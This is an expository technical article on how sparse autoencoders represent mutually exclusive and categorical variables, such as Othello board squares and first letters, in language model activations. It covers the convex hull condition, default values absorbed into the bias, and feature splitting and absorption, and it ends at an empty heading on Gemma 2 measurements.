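# How sparse dictionaries represent mutually exclusive and categorical variables in language model activations

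## Categorical variables and sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions whose weighted sums approximate a neural network's activations, using only a few directions at a time. Interpretability researchers use these dictionaries to split a language model's activations into parts a person can name, such as parts for French text or legal citations. A categorical variable is a property that takes exactly one of K values at a time. Examples include the state of a square on a game board (empty, or holding one player's disc or the other's), a word's position in a text, and whether an essay argues for or against a proposal. Dictionary elements switch on and off individually, whereas each value of a categorical variable rules out the others. Researchers disagree about how faithfully a sparse dictionary can represent such a variable.

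### Activations, directions and superposition

For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, the activation. A small model may use 512 numbers, a large one many thousands. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in the space is a fixed pattern that an activation can contain more or less of. Much work on dictionaries rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

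h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

The activation h on input x is roughly a sum of fixed directions w, one per property, each multiplied by the value ρ of its property on x. A property with its own direction is called a feature.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may use far more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of others. Shi and colleagues work through two small examples. In the first, two features share a single dimension, where one adds +1 and the other adds −1. A readout that treats negative numbers as zero can recover each feature, except when both occur at once and cancel. In the second, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any one of them alone can be read back exactly, but all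 three at equal strength sum to zero, the same result as when none is present.

In the one-dimensional case the two features are independent, so if each occurs with probability p, they occur together and collide with probability p². Mutually exclusive values never occur together, so they can share a line or a plane without causing these errors. This is a reason to expect a model to store them in directions that point away from each other.

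### The sparse autoencoder

The commonest way to learn a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activations while using few hidden units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer language model. With slightly simplified symbols, their SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

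x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x now stands for the activation itself and x̂ for its reconstruction. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias c, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output zᵢ is the firing strength of one hidden unit, or latent, and dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction. The decoder's bias b is the whole reconstruction when no latent fires. The number of latents, m, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

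Training minimises the squared error plus a charge for activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Training also fixes each dᵢ at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by scaling its latents down and its directions up. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. Both methods keep L0, the average number of latents active on an input, small.

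Because ReLU never outputs a negative number, latent i can move the reconstruction away from b along dᵢ but not along −dᵢ. A property that varies in both directions from b therefore needs two latents with opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes this restriction to non-negative outputs as common but not essential. Without it, one latent could represent both directions.

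In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) aim for a dictionary that has, for every feature of the network, an element pointing in nearly the same direction. This aim is clear enough for a feature like "this text is in French", but less clear for a square on a game board, where the feature might be "this square is mine" or the state of the square as a whole.

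### One value at a time

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with 512-dimensional activations that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested whether its activations encode the state of the board. For each square, they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property off the activations. With the labels black, white and empty, the probes reached at most about 75% accuracy. With the labels mine, yours and empty, relative to the player whose turn it is, they reached 99.6%, which is evidence that the model linearly represents discs by owner rather than by colour.

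A square is an *always-on* variable because it has a state at every move. Other categorical variables are *sometimes absent*. For example, a token may name one of the twelve months, but most tokens name none. In Dorrell's notation, value i occurs with probability qᵢ, and the variable has no value with probability q₀, which is 0 for an always-on variable. A *one-hot code* gives each value its own unit and turns on only the unit for the current value, so empty, mine and yours become (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). When a sometimes-absent variable has no value, its code is all zeros.

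Two values are *anticorrelated* when they occur together less often than chance alone would bring about, and exclusive values never do. To see how strong the effect is, let Xᵢ be 1 when value i holds and 0 otherwise. The average of Xᵢ is qᵢ. The product XᵢXⱼ is always 0, because two different values never hold at once. So

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ] = 0 − qᵢqⱼ = −qᵢqⱼ

The variance of Xᵢ is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

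corr(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = −√( qᵢqⱼ / ((1 − qᵢ)(1 − qⱼ)) )

If an always-on variable has K equally likely values, the correlation between any two of them is −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two values and −1/2 for three. With unequal frequencies, such as a square that is empty 60% of the time and mine or yours 20% each, the correlation between mine and yours is only −0.25, while that between empty and mine is about −0.61. The correlation between rare values is close to zero. If each month name appears once in ten thousand tokens, "March" and "April" have a correlation of about −0.0001, although no token is ever both. Strong anticorrelation therefore occurs mainly in variables that have few values and are present most of the time.

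Exactly one value of an always-on variable holds on every input, so X₁ + X₂ + … + X_K = 1. If we subtract each indicator's average from it, the centred indicators sum to 0, so any one of them follows from the others and only K − 1 are free to vary. The same constraint applies inside the model, whatever directions it uses. Suppose value i has probability qᵢ and contributes a vector uᵢ to the activation, and let m = q₁u₁ + … + q_Ku_K be the average contribution. The differences uᵢ − m, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Two values lie on a line, three in a plane, and four in a three-dimensional space, and in each case they form the corners of a simplex.

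For a typical Othello square, the simplex is an equilateral triangle. The directions from its centre to its corners are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −1/2, which is also the correlation between any two of three equally likely values. Three values span only two dimensions, and alfredclwong (2025) recounts in *othello gpt 0* that Neel Nanda used this to turn his three-way probes into two contrasts, empty against occupied and theirs against mine. The four centre squares start the game with discs on them and can never be empty, so their triangle reduces to a line. A variable that is sometimes absent has an extra corner for "no value" and can span K dimensions.

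Dorrell concludes that if an always-on variable has one element per value, those elements are linearly dependent in an optimal dictionary and cannot all be perpendicular. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes for legal and illegal moves in OthelloGPT and found a cosine of −0.83 between the two directions. The directions for three kinds of rule violation also had negative cosines with each other. These results are consistent with exclusive classes having directions that point away from each other, but part of the effect may come from the labels, since a classifier trained on exclusive labels tends to learn opposing directions anyway.

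### Five codes for one square

An SAE learns without labels, and its equations don't group empty, mine and yours together. Several codes can reproduce the same triangle.

| Code | Square is empty | Square is mine | Square is yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | "empty" fires | "mine" fires | "yours" fires |
| Default value in the bias | nothing fires | "mine" fires | "yours" fires |
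| Opposite pair | nothing fires, or a separate latent | latent along d fires | latent along −d fires |
| Conjunctions with other squares | one of many latents | one of many latents | one of many latents |
| One block | block at its "empty" corner | block at its "mine" corner | block at its "yours" corner |

With one latent per value, the inputs on which each latent fires most strongly all share that value, so an analyst can label the latent easily. But the whole board needs 188 latents (three for each of 60 squares and two for each of the centre four), and 64 of them fire at every move. A TopK dictionary with k below 64 cannot represent the board this way.

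Making one value the default reduces the number of active latents. If the bias b already contains "empty" for every square, only occupied squares need a latent. Each move adds one disc to the initial four, so 5 latents fire after the first move and 54 after the fiftieth. The analyst finds latents for "mine" and "yours" but none for "empty", and has to infer that a square is empty when neither fires. An occupied square whose latent failed to fire would look the same. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of inference in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, where they extracted logical rules for individual neurons and rewrote "not theirs and not empty" as "mine".

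An opposite pair of latents suits the centre squares, where mine and yours are the two ends of a line and b can lie between them. The two latents never fire together, and their decoder directions have a cosine of −1. Someone who inspects latents one at a time could easily count them as two features and miss that they represent one variable. On the other 60 squares, the pair covers only the contrast between mine and yours, so "empty" must lie near the midpoint or get its own latent.

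Conjunction latents fire for a combination, such as "this square is mine and the one to its left is yours". One active latent can then replace two, which reduces the sparsity penalty. But two squares have nine combinations and three have 27, so the dictionary has room for only the common ones. An analyst looking for "mine" finds several latents, each of which is reliable when it fires but doesn't fire in most cases where the square is mine.

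The last code replaces single directions with blocks, which are groups of directions that the dictionary switches on or off together. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) write the activation as a sum over a few active blocks, x = Σ z_gD_g + noise, where D_g holds the b directions of block g and z_g holds b coordinates (b here is the number of directions, not the bias). Their method selects blocks by the length of z_g and lets the coordinates take either sign. Applying ReLU to each coordinate would confine the block to a cone, a wedge of its subspace. A block of two directions can represent the entire triangle. The analyst gets a scatter plot with three clusters instead of three latents, and has to find and name the clusters. If the centre of the triangle is at zero, the block is also active at every move, so it always takes up one of the few places for active blocks.

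### Scoring a latent, and three views

Researchers find out which code a dictionary has learned by treating each latent as a yes-or-no classifier. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, count a latent as on when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, then compare it with a property of the board. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the property holds. *Recall* is the share of cases of the property on which the latent fires. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

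Suppose a square is "mine" in 2,000 positions, and a conjunction latent fires in 196 of those and in 4 others. Its precision is 0.98, its recall 0.098 and its F1 about 0.18. A latent devoted to "mine" would score close to 1 on all three. But a dictionary can still represent the variable when scores are low. Under a default code, no latent scores well for "empty", but the square can be identified as empty because neither of the other two latents fires. (Karvonen and colleagues leave empty squares out of their scoring.) In a block, every coordinate may score poorly even if the plane separates the three states perfectly.

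There are three views on how a dictionary should represent a categorical variable. The first is that one element per value is a sound description. Dorrell's mathematics supports this, since one-hot codes are stable solutions of the dictionary objective under fairly broad conditions. The second is that separate elements are the right target but sparsity training distorts them, for instance by splitting a value into narrower ones or by producing a latent that fails to fire on some instances of its value, and that better training can fix much of this. The third is that a single direction is the wrong unit and a categorical variable needs a block of directions. Fel and colleagues argue for blocks in vision models. For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE with one direction per latent breaks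 a multi-dimensional feature into fragments. For an Othello square, the disagreement is over whether an analyst should look for three latents, three latents with gaps that better training could fill, or one plane containing three clusters.

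## The view that one dictionary element per value is a sound description

The case for one latent per value starts with the sparsity penalty, which increases with the sum of the latents' strengths. A latent that points at an activation a distance r from the dictionary's bias can reconstruct it with strength r. If two latents pointing in different directions reconstruct it together, their strengths add up to more than r, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. For example, if the two directions are perpendicular and the activation lies midway between them, the total is 1.41r.

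If nothing else varies, each value of a categorical variable puts the activation at one fixed point, and the dictionary can reconstruct that point with a single latent. Only one value holds at a time, so at most one of these latents is active, however many values there are. When properties can occur together, such as "in French" and "about law", the dictionary must either activate two latents at once, which increases the sparsity penalty, or use a third for the combination. Dorrell finds that the pressure towards exclusive latents is strong enough to turn even nested categories, such as dogs and labradors, into exclusive ones.

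### The condition on any two latents

Dorrell minimises the SAE loss given earlier, with the weight of the L1 penalty written as 2λ, and optimises the non-negative strengths z directly for each input. An SAE instead uses an encoder to compute them from the activation.

At a minimum of this loss, no small change to the code can lower it. One such change leaves the reconstruction exactly as it was. Take two latents k and j whose directions have cosine cos θₖⱼ. Subtract a small amount δzⱼ from zₖ on every input, and make up for it by adding δdₖ to dⱼ. Only the penalty changes:

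- Latent k fires less, by δ times the average of zⱼ.
- Direction dⱼ gets longer by about δ cos θₖⱼ. Scaling it back to length one means scaling zⱼ up, which costs δ cos θₖⱼ times the average of zⱼ.
- On inputs where k was off and j on, zₖ is now negative, which the loss forbids. Raising zₖ by a constant on all inputs fixes this, and the bias can cancel the constant. The constant has to be δ times the largest zⱼ that occurs while k is off.

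The change pays unless that largest zⱼ is at least (1 − cos θₖⱼ) times the average zⱼ. Running the change in reverse gives a lower limit in the same way. If uⱼ stands for zⱼ divided by its own average, the two limits together are

smallest uⱼ while k is off ≤ 1 − cos θₖⱼ ≤ largest uⱼ while k is off

With more than two latents, changes can involve several of them at once, and the condition covers them jointly. For each latent k, the list of numbers 1 − cos θₖⱼ, one for every j, must be a weighted average of the lists (u₁, …, uₘ) that occur while k is off. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of those lists, so this is a convex hull condition. (Dorrell's version subtracts 1 from both sides.)

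Most sparse latents can easily meet the condition. Even for two opposite directions, where 1 − cos θ is 2, j only has to reach twice its average strength at some point while k is off. A latent that is active on 1% of inputs reaches about a hundred times its average whenever it fires. Two latents fail the condition when one restricts the range of the other, for example when j never fires without k. Dorrell also trained two-latent dictionaries on synthetic data with two sources, and the latents mixed the sources only where the condition predicted they would.

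### The exact form for a categorical variable

Now give each value of a categorical variable its own latent. Value j holds with probability qⱼ, and its latent fires at a fixed strength when it does, so uⱼ is 1/qⱼ on those inputs and 0 on all others. While latent k is off, the input either has some other value j, with uⱼ = 1/qⱼ and every other u at zero, or has no value, with every u at zero. To make a weighted average come out at 1 − cos θₖⱼ in position j, the inputs with value j must have a total weight of qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ). The weights have to sum to 1, and inputs with no value can take up whatever is left over. So if the variable is sometimes absent, the one-hot code meets the condition exactly when, for every k,

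Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1, summing over the values j other than k

A variable might take each of four values with probability 0.2 and be absent with probability 0.2. If the four directions are perpendicular, every cosine is 0, the sum is 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the code passes. If three of the directions point exactly opposite to the fourth, the sum for the fourth is 3 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the code fails.

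It is easy to see what goes wrong in the second case. All the activations lie on a line, with 60% of them one unit to the left of the "no value" point and 20% one unit to the right. With the bias at "no value", a latent fires at strength 1 on 80% of inputs, for an average activity of 0.8. If the bias moves to the left-hand point, the 60% cost nothing, the inputs with no value cost 1 and the fourth value costs 2, for an average of 0.6. (Three values at the same point would be indistinguishable, of course. Spacing them out along the line changes the figures but still favours moving the bias.)

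Opposed directions are the worst case, since each term is then 2qⱼ. If a one-hot code meets the condition in that case, it meets it for any arrangement of directions. This requires the values other than k to have a total probability of at most 1/2 for every k, which means that absence and the rarest value together make up at least half of all inputs. With K equally likely values, absence must have a probability of at least (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)), which is 1/3 for four values and approaches 1/2 as K grows. So once a variable is absent about half the time, the one-hot code meets the condition however its values are arranged. Month names are far below the limit. If each appears once in ten thousand tokens, the largest possible sum is 2 × 11 × 0.0001, or about 0.002.

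These cosines compare the dictionary's directions, which may differ from the directions the model uses. Dorrell shows that the two sets of directions match as λ goes to zero, provided the variable is sometimes absent. At larger λ, correlations between values tilt the dictionary's directions slightly, so the dictionary gives nearly perpendicular latents for values that the model stores along perpendicular directions.

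Dorrell tested whether a real SAE meets the condition, using one with 24,576 latents trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On text like its training data, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them broke the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% brought in 77 million pairs, again with no violations. For 25 latents that came closest to failing, the joint condition on up to 100 others also held. Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the SAE to code or foreign-language text. The result shows that training had reached something like an optimum in this respect, but the pairwise test is lenient because a single token on which j fires strongly while k is off can be enough for a pair to pass. Dorrell also didn't single out latents for categorical variables, so the test doesn't show that GPT-2's categories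 have one latent each.

### Variables that always have a value

If a variable is never absent, there are no "no value" inputs to take up the leftover weight, and the sum must equal exactly 1. Perpendicular latents do not meet this condition, because their sum is 1 − qₖ, which is always less than 1. For three equally likely values at distance 1 from the bias along perpendicular directions, the average activity is 1. Moving the bias to the centre of the triangle they form brings all three within 0.82 of it. This can reduce the penalty by 18% with no loss of accuracy, and the directions from the new bias to the values are 120 degrees apart.

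These new directions do satisfy the condition. For K equally likely values at the corners of a regular simplex with the bias at its centre, every cosine is −1/(K − 1), and the sum is

(K − 1) × (1/K) × (1 + 1/(K − 1)) = 1

However, this is at the boundary of what the condition allows. Dorrell notes that some changes there leave the loss unchanged to first order, so second-order terms decide whether the code is stable. One such change is a small shift of the bias from the centre of the simplex, which brings it closer to some values and further from others, so the effects on the loss cancel to first order.

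Another of Dorrell's results answers the question for a variable on its own. If a dictionary has as many latents as it can use, one latent points from the bias to each activation, as in the argument at the start of this section, and activations in the same direction can share a latent. When λ is small, the penalty on an input is then proportional to its distance from the bias. The best bias is therefore the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. (The mean minimises the average *squared* distance.) For equally likely values on a regular simplex, the centre is a geometric median. With three or more values it is the only one, so moving the bias away from it raises the penalty. One latent per value is then the best code overall, which supports this view.

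### When a common value disappears into the bias

In practice, the values of a variable are rarely equally likely. When the bias is the geometric median, each value pulls it with a force equal to that value's frequency, regardless of distance. If one value is common enough, the bias sits exactly at that value despite the pull of the others.

Take three equidistant values, the first with frequency p and the other two with (1 − p)/2 each. Seen from the first corner of the triangle, the other two are 60 degrees apart, so their combined pull is

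2 × (1 − p)/2 × cos 30° = 0.866(1 − p)

If p ≥ 0.866/1.866, or about 46%, the bias stays at the first corner and the first value has no latent. If p is smaller, the bias lies inside the triangle and all three values have latents, but the latent for the most common value fires weakly because the bias is close to that value's corner.

The threshold depends on the number of values. The table shows it next to the earlier threshold for absence. The whole table assumes a small λ, and the last column also assumes equidistant values.

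| Number of values | Absence needed before every arrangement of K equally likely values passes | Frequency at which one value of an always-on variable moves into the bias, if the others are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 46% |
| 4 | 33% | 45% |
| 12 | 45% | 42% |
| very many | 50% | 41% |

With two values, the 50% threshold matches Dorrell's separate analysis of data on a line, where a variable needs one latent if it sits at its lowest point more than half the time, and an opposite pair otherwise. A value that holds on more than half of inputs always ends up in the bias, whatever the distances, because the other values can't outweigh it even if they all lie in the same direction from it. A larger λ lowers the threshold a little, since the best dictionary has no active latents for activations within λ of the bias.

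The earlier Othello square is empty 60% of the time, and its three states are equidistant, one unit apart. Average activity is 0.58 with the bias at the centre of the triangle and 0.40 with the bias at "empty", so "empty" becomes the default. A full game fills the 60 outer squares in 60 moves, so the average square is empty about half the time, only just above the threshold. Under these assumptions, squares that usually fill late should have two latents and squares that fill early should have three, so an SAE that gave different squares different codes would not necessarily have failed to learn something.

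### What an analyst loses

If a variable's default value has no latent, an analyst can't search for one or use strongly activating examples to learn what the value is. Suppose 90% of an SAE's training text is English, and consider language separately from other variables. The theory predicts latents for French and German but none for English, so an analyst who finds no "English" latent could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the language of English text.

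Intervening on the model is also harder. An experimenter can push it towards French by turning up the French latent, but can push it towards English only by turning down the latents for other languages, which does nothing if none is active. Reading the bias doesn't help much, because it is a single vector that sums the defaults of every variable the dictionary covers.

The remaining latents also change meaning. The directions for "mine" and "yours" have a cosine of −1/2 when measured from the centre of the triangle, which suggests that they are alternatives. Measured from the "empty" corner, their cosine is +1/2, because both then include a component for "occupied". An analyst who groups latents by similarity would put them together as related concepts and might not notice that they exclude each other. The default depends on how often each value occurs in the SAE's training data, so a second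 SAE trained on the same model with a different mix of text can have a different default.

None of this makes the description wrong, because an analyst who knows which latents belong to the variable can still infer the default value when the others are inactive, as with the empty square. When a variable is usually absent, its default is "no value", and leaving out a latent for it loses little useful information. Nobody needs a latent for "this token is not a month".

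### Theorems about recovering the true features

Dorrell's results describe optimal dictionaries. Other researchers start from data with known features and ask whether an SAE finds them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the features are independent, that each is zero with probability S, and that no two of their directions have a positive dot product. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no bias or L1 penalty. As S approaches 1, the best such SAE recovers every feature, and this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

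At lower sparsity, recovery generally fails. In one example with three features, the second and third have opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the opposed features partly cancel, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The paper calls the drop from 1.0 to 0.2 shrinking and the drop from 0.8 to 0 vanishing. According to the paper, neither error affects an input with only one active feature.

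This is the situation of a single categorical variable. The theorem assumes independent features, which the variable's values are not, but the proof needs independence only to make collisions negligible when features are rare, and exclusive values never collide. If their directions have no positive dot products, one latent per value reconstructs every input perfectly, even when the values are common. A whole board is different because its 64 squares each contribute a value at the same time, and values of different squares can cancel if their directions overlap. Cui and colleagues draw the pessimistic conclusion that SAEs only approximate the true features at realistic levels of sparsity.

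Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the loss with an approximation that counts only inputs with one active feature. They prove that this approximation is close to the real loss when each of n features is active on at most 1/n of inputs, and that a dictionary of the true features brings the approximation near zero if the features' directions overlap little. When there are more latents than features, other dictionaries can also reach zero, and some of them contain none of the true features. Dorrell cites the work for a stronger result, that only the true features minimise this loss, which would strongly support one latent per value, but the paper's current version does not prove it.

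Their loss, like that of Cui and colleagues, leaves out the L1 penalty. For exclusive values, the penalty would break many of these ties, because one latent that points at a value incurs a smaller penalty than a combination of latents that reaches the same point. But training may not find the solution with the lowest loss. In a synthetic test with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time, Tang and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched its direction with a cosine above 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features and a ReLU SAE recovered none. About ten features were active at once in this test, so it is well outside the range that their approximation covers and also far from the case of a single categorical variable.

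*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, if its sparsity is set correctly and, for any two features, each is often active without the other. Mutually exclusive values meet this last condition fully because they are never active together. However, the theorem also assumes that activation strengths vary over a range, which doesn't fit a value that is only on or off. The paper's other theorem, that the true dictionary is the only efficient one, doesn't apply to exclusive values because it requires every combination of features up to a certain size to occur.

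A third theorem comes closer because it covers families in which a parent feature is active together with exactly one of two children. This is equivalent to a two-valued variable with an extra feature for "has a value". If a family is common enough, a good dictionary has one latent that fires with the parent and one for each child. Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, which suggests that many latents reflect the model rather than the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues didn't check how many of these latents represent values of a categorical variable.

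These theorems describe good solutions but don't guarantee that training reaches one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves such a guarantee for a training method that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. The method recovers all the features when the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures of them and meet certain further conditions. The proof doesn't cover most published SAEs, which were trained in other ways.

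### How far Dorrell's results reach

Dorrell states that the convex hull condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient. The one-hot code for the four perpendicular values from earlier passes comfortably, at 0.6, but the condition only covers changes to existing latents. A dictionary with a spare latent can do better by moving the bias about 0.14 units along each of the four directions and using the spare latent for "no value". This reduces the average activity from 0.80 to 0.77, and every value still has its own latent.

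The second limit is that the theory leaves out the encoder. This matters little for one variable, because a ReLU encoder can pick out each corner of a simplex. When many variables share a space and their directions overlap, an SAE may be unable to compute the optimal strengths, and the latents it learns can differ from those in the theory. The result on wide dictionaries also supports one latent per value only when there is a single variable. With several variables, a dictionary needs a latent for every combination of values to have one pointing straight at each activation, and latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows.

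Dorrell analyses only the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so distance from the bias doesn't matter and the 46% threshold doesn't apply. A default value would still free one of the k elements the SAE can activate on each input.

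## The view that sparsity training distorts categories: splitting and absorption

Using one latent per value suits a variable whose values are mutually exclusive. But the sparsity penalty applies to every feature, and it favours latents that don't fire together even where the model's features do occur together. A set of latents that never fire together is therefore only weak evidence that the model has a categorical variable. Researchers who think sparsity training distorts categories see this as the main fault of SAEs. In their view, the latents look like clean categories, but training places the boundaries wherever that reduces latent activity.

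### How a nested pair becomes exclusive

Suppose a model adds a "dog" direction to its activation whenever a text mentions a dog, and also a "labrador" direction when the dog is a labrador. The two directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Dogs occur on 5% of tokens, including the 1% where the dog is a labrador. A dictionary with these two directions activates two latents for a labrador and one for any other dog, for an average of 0.01 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.06 active latents per token.

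If the second latent's direction changes to "dog plus labrador" and the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors, the reconstruction is still exact, but every dog activates only one latent, and the average drops to 0.05. The L1 penalty also decreases, because labradors are now represented by one latent with a strength of 1.41 instead of two with a total strength of 2.

In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent includes the general latent's direction in those cases. If every dog breed gets a latent and the general dog latent disappears, the result is *feature splitting*. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any dog without a latent of its own".

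The convex hull condition leads to the same result. "Labrador" is always zero while "dog" is off, so both limits on 1 − cos θ are 0 and the cosine must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a strictly nested pair of latents unless they point in the same direction. After absorption, the "dog" latent means "dog other than a labrador". While it is off, the "labrador" latent sometimes fires at a hundred times its average, and 1 − cos θ is now about 0.29, well within the limits.

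Dorrell's test on GPT-2 small found no violations, so none of the roughly 3,700 latents fired on every token where another one did, unless the two had the same direction. The violations on unfamiliar text were mostly nested pairs, in which one latent fired everywhere the other did. For example, one latent fired on stray spaces in prose but on every indentation in code, including all the nested indentations where a second latent fired. In ordinary text, the second latent responds to islands and beaches, so there was no reason for training to separate the two.

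### Why splitting has no natural end

A dictionary can merge independent features as well as nested ones, by learning a latent for their conjunction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and give the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

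With an unlimited number of latents, this process continues until each ray of data (a half-line from the bias) has its own latent. Dorrell also gives a test for when to stop adding latents. If the L1 penalty has weight 2λ and no activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ, adding a latent can't reduce the loss, and a locally optimal dictionary is also globally optimal. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane, only four latents became active, one for each arm.

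A single categorical variable is like the cross, so splitting stops at K latents or fewer. But language model activations contain many variables at once. Ten independent variables with three values each need 30 latents at one per value, but they have 59,049 combinations. If the strengths of the features also vary continuously, the number of rays is unlimited.

Real dictionaries are far too small to give every ray a latent, so they must leave out most combinations and some rare features. With an L1 weight of 0.1, using a spare latent for a rare feature of length one that the dictionary otherwise misses would lower the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs. Using it for a combination of two perpendicular features that already have latents would lower the loss by about 0.056 each time they occur together. The combination therefore reduces the total loss more if it occurs more than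 about 16 times as often as the rare feature. A missing latent for a rare value may only mean that common combinations elsewhere in the text used up the available latents.

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in their one-layer model split in larger dictionaries into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest represent concepts from the smaller one more sparsely. Peng and colleagues found that most directions in a small SAE reappear in larger ones. The two findings are compatible because old latents can persist while many of the new ones are refinements of them.

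### First letters as a 26-valued variable

A token that consists of English letters starts with exactly one of 26 letters, and a comma or a number starts with none. First-letter identity is therefore a categorical variable that is sometimes absent. If the model stores the letters along perpendicular directions, one latent per letter meets the convex hull condition, because the sum in that condition is the total probability of the other letters. But every word always starts with the same letter, so a feature for a word such as "short" is nested inside the feature for its first letter.

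Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and first tested it on artificial data. Their four features had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of exactly 1. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, using an L1 penalty. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four.

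They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did, but kept its rate at 5%. Now one latent had the direction of feature 0 but fired only when feature 1 was absent. Another fired for feature 1, and its direction was the sum of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. It had exactly as many latents as features, so absorption doesn't require an oversized dictionary.

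A short proof shows why absorption lowers the loss. Let p be the direction of the parent (feature 0), c the direction of the child (feature 1), and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1.

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | p − δc | p |
| Child latent | c | c + δp |

When only the parent is present, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the output is p. When both are present, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

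(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total strength on these inputs is 2 − δ. In the toy model, the average total for the two latents falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to become longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, absorption still lowers the total on these inputs, from 2 to 1.41.

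In this family of solutions, the encoder and decoder directions are the same only when δ is 0. An SAE that encodes and decodes with the same weights, as in the theorem of Cui and colleagues, therefore can't absorb in this way. But separate weights help the encoder correct for overlap between features, so sharing them makes reconstruction less accurate when features are in superposition.

Chanin and colleagues also relaxed the assumptions and found *partial absorption*, where the parent latent still fires on the child's inputs but more weakly:

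| Setting | Parent latent when only the parent is present | Parent latent when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Child occurs only with the parent, all strengths fixed | fires fully | silent |
| Child occurs only with the parent, parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0.22 at parent strength 1.00, 0.12 at 0.90, 0 at 0.75 |
| 5% of the child's occurrences are without the parent | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the second setting, the child latent carries a fixed amount of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds a small correction. A threshold that ignores weak activations would count the parent latent as inactive. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty but limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Absorption leaves room under this limit for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere.

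### The measurements on Gemma 2

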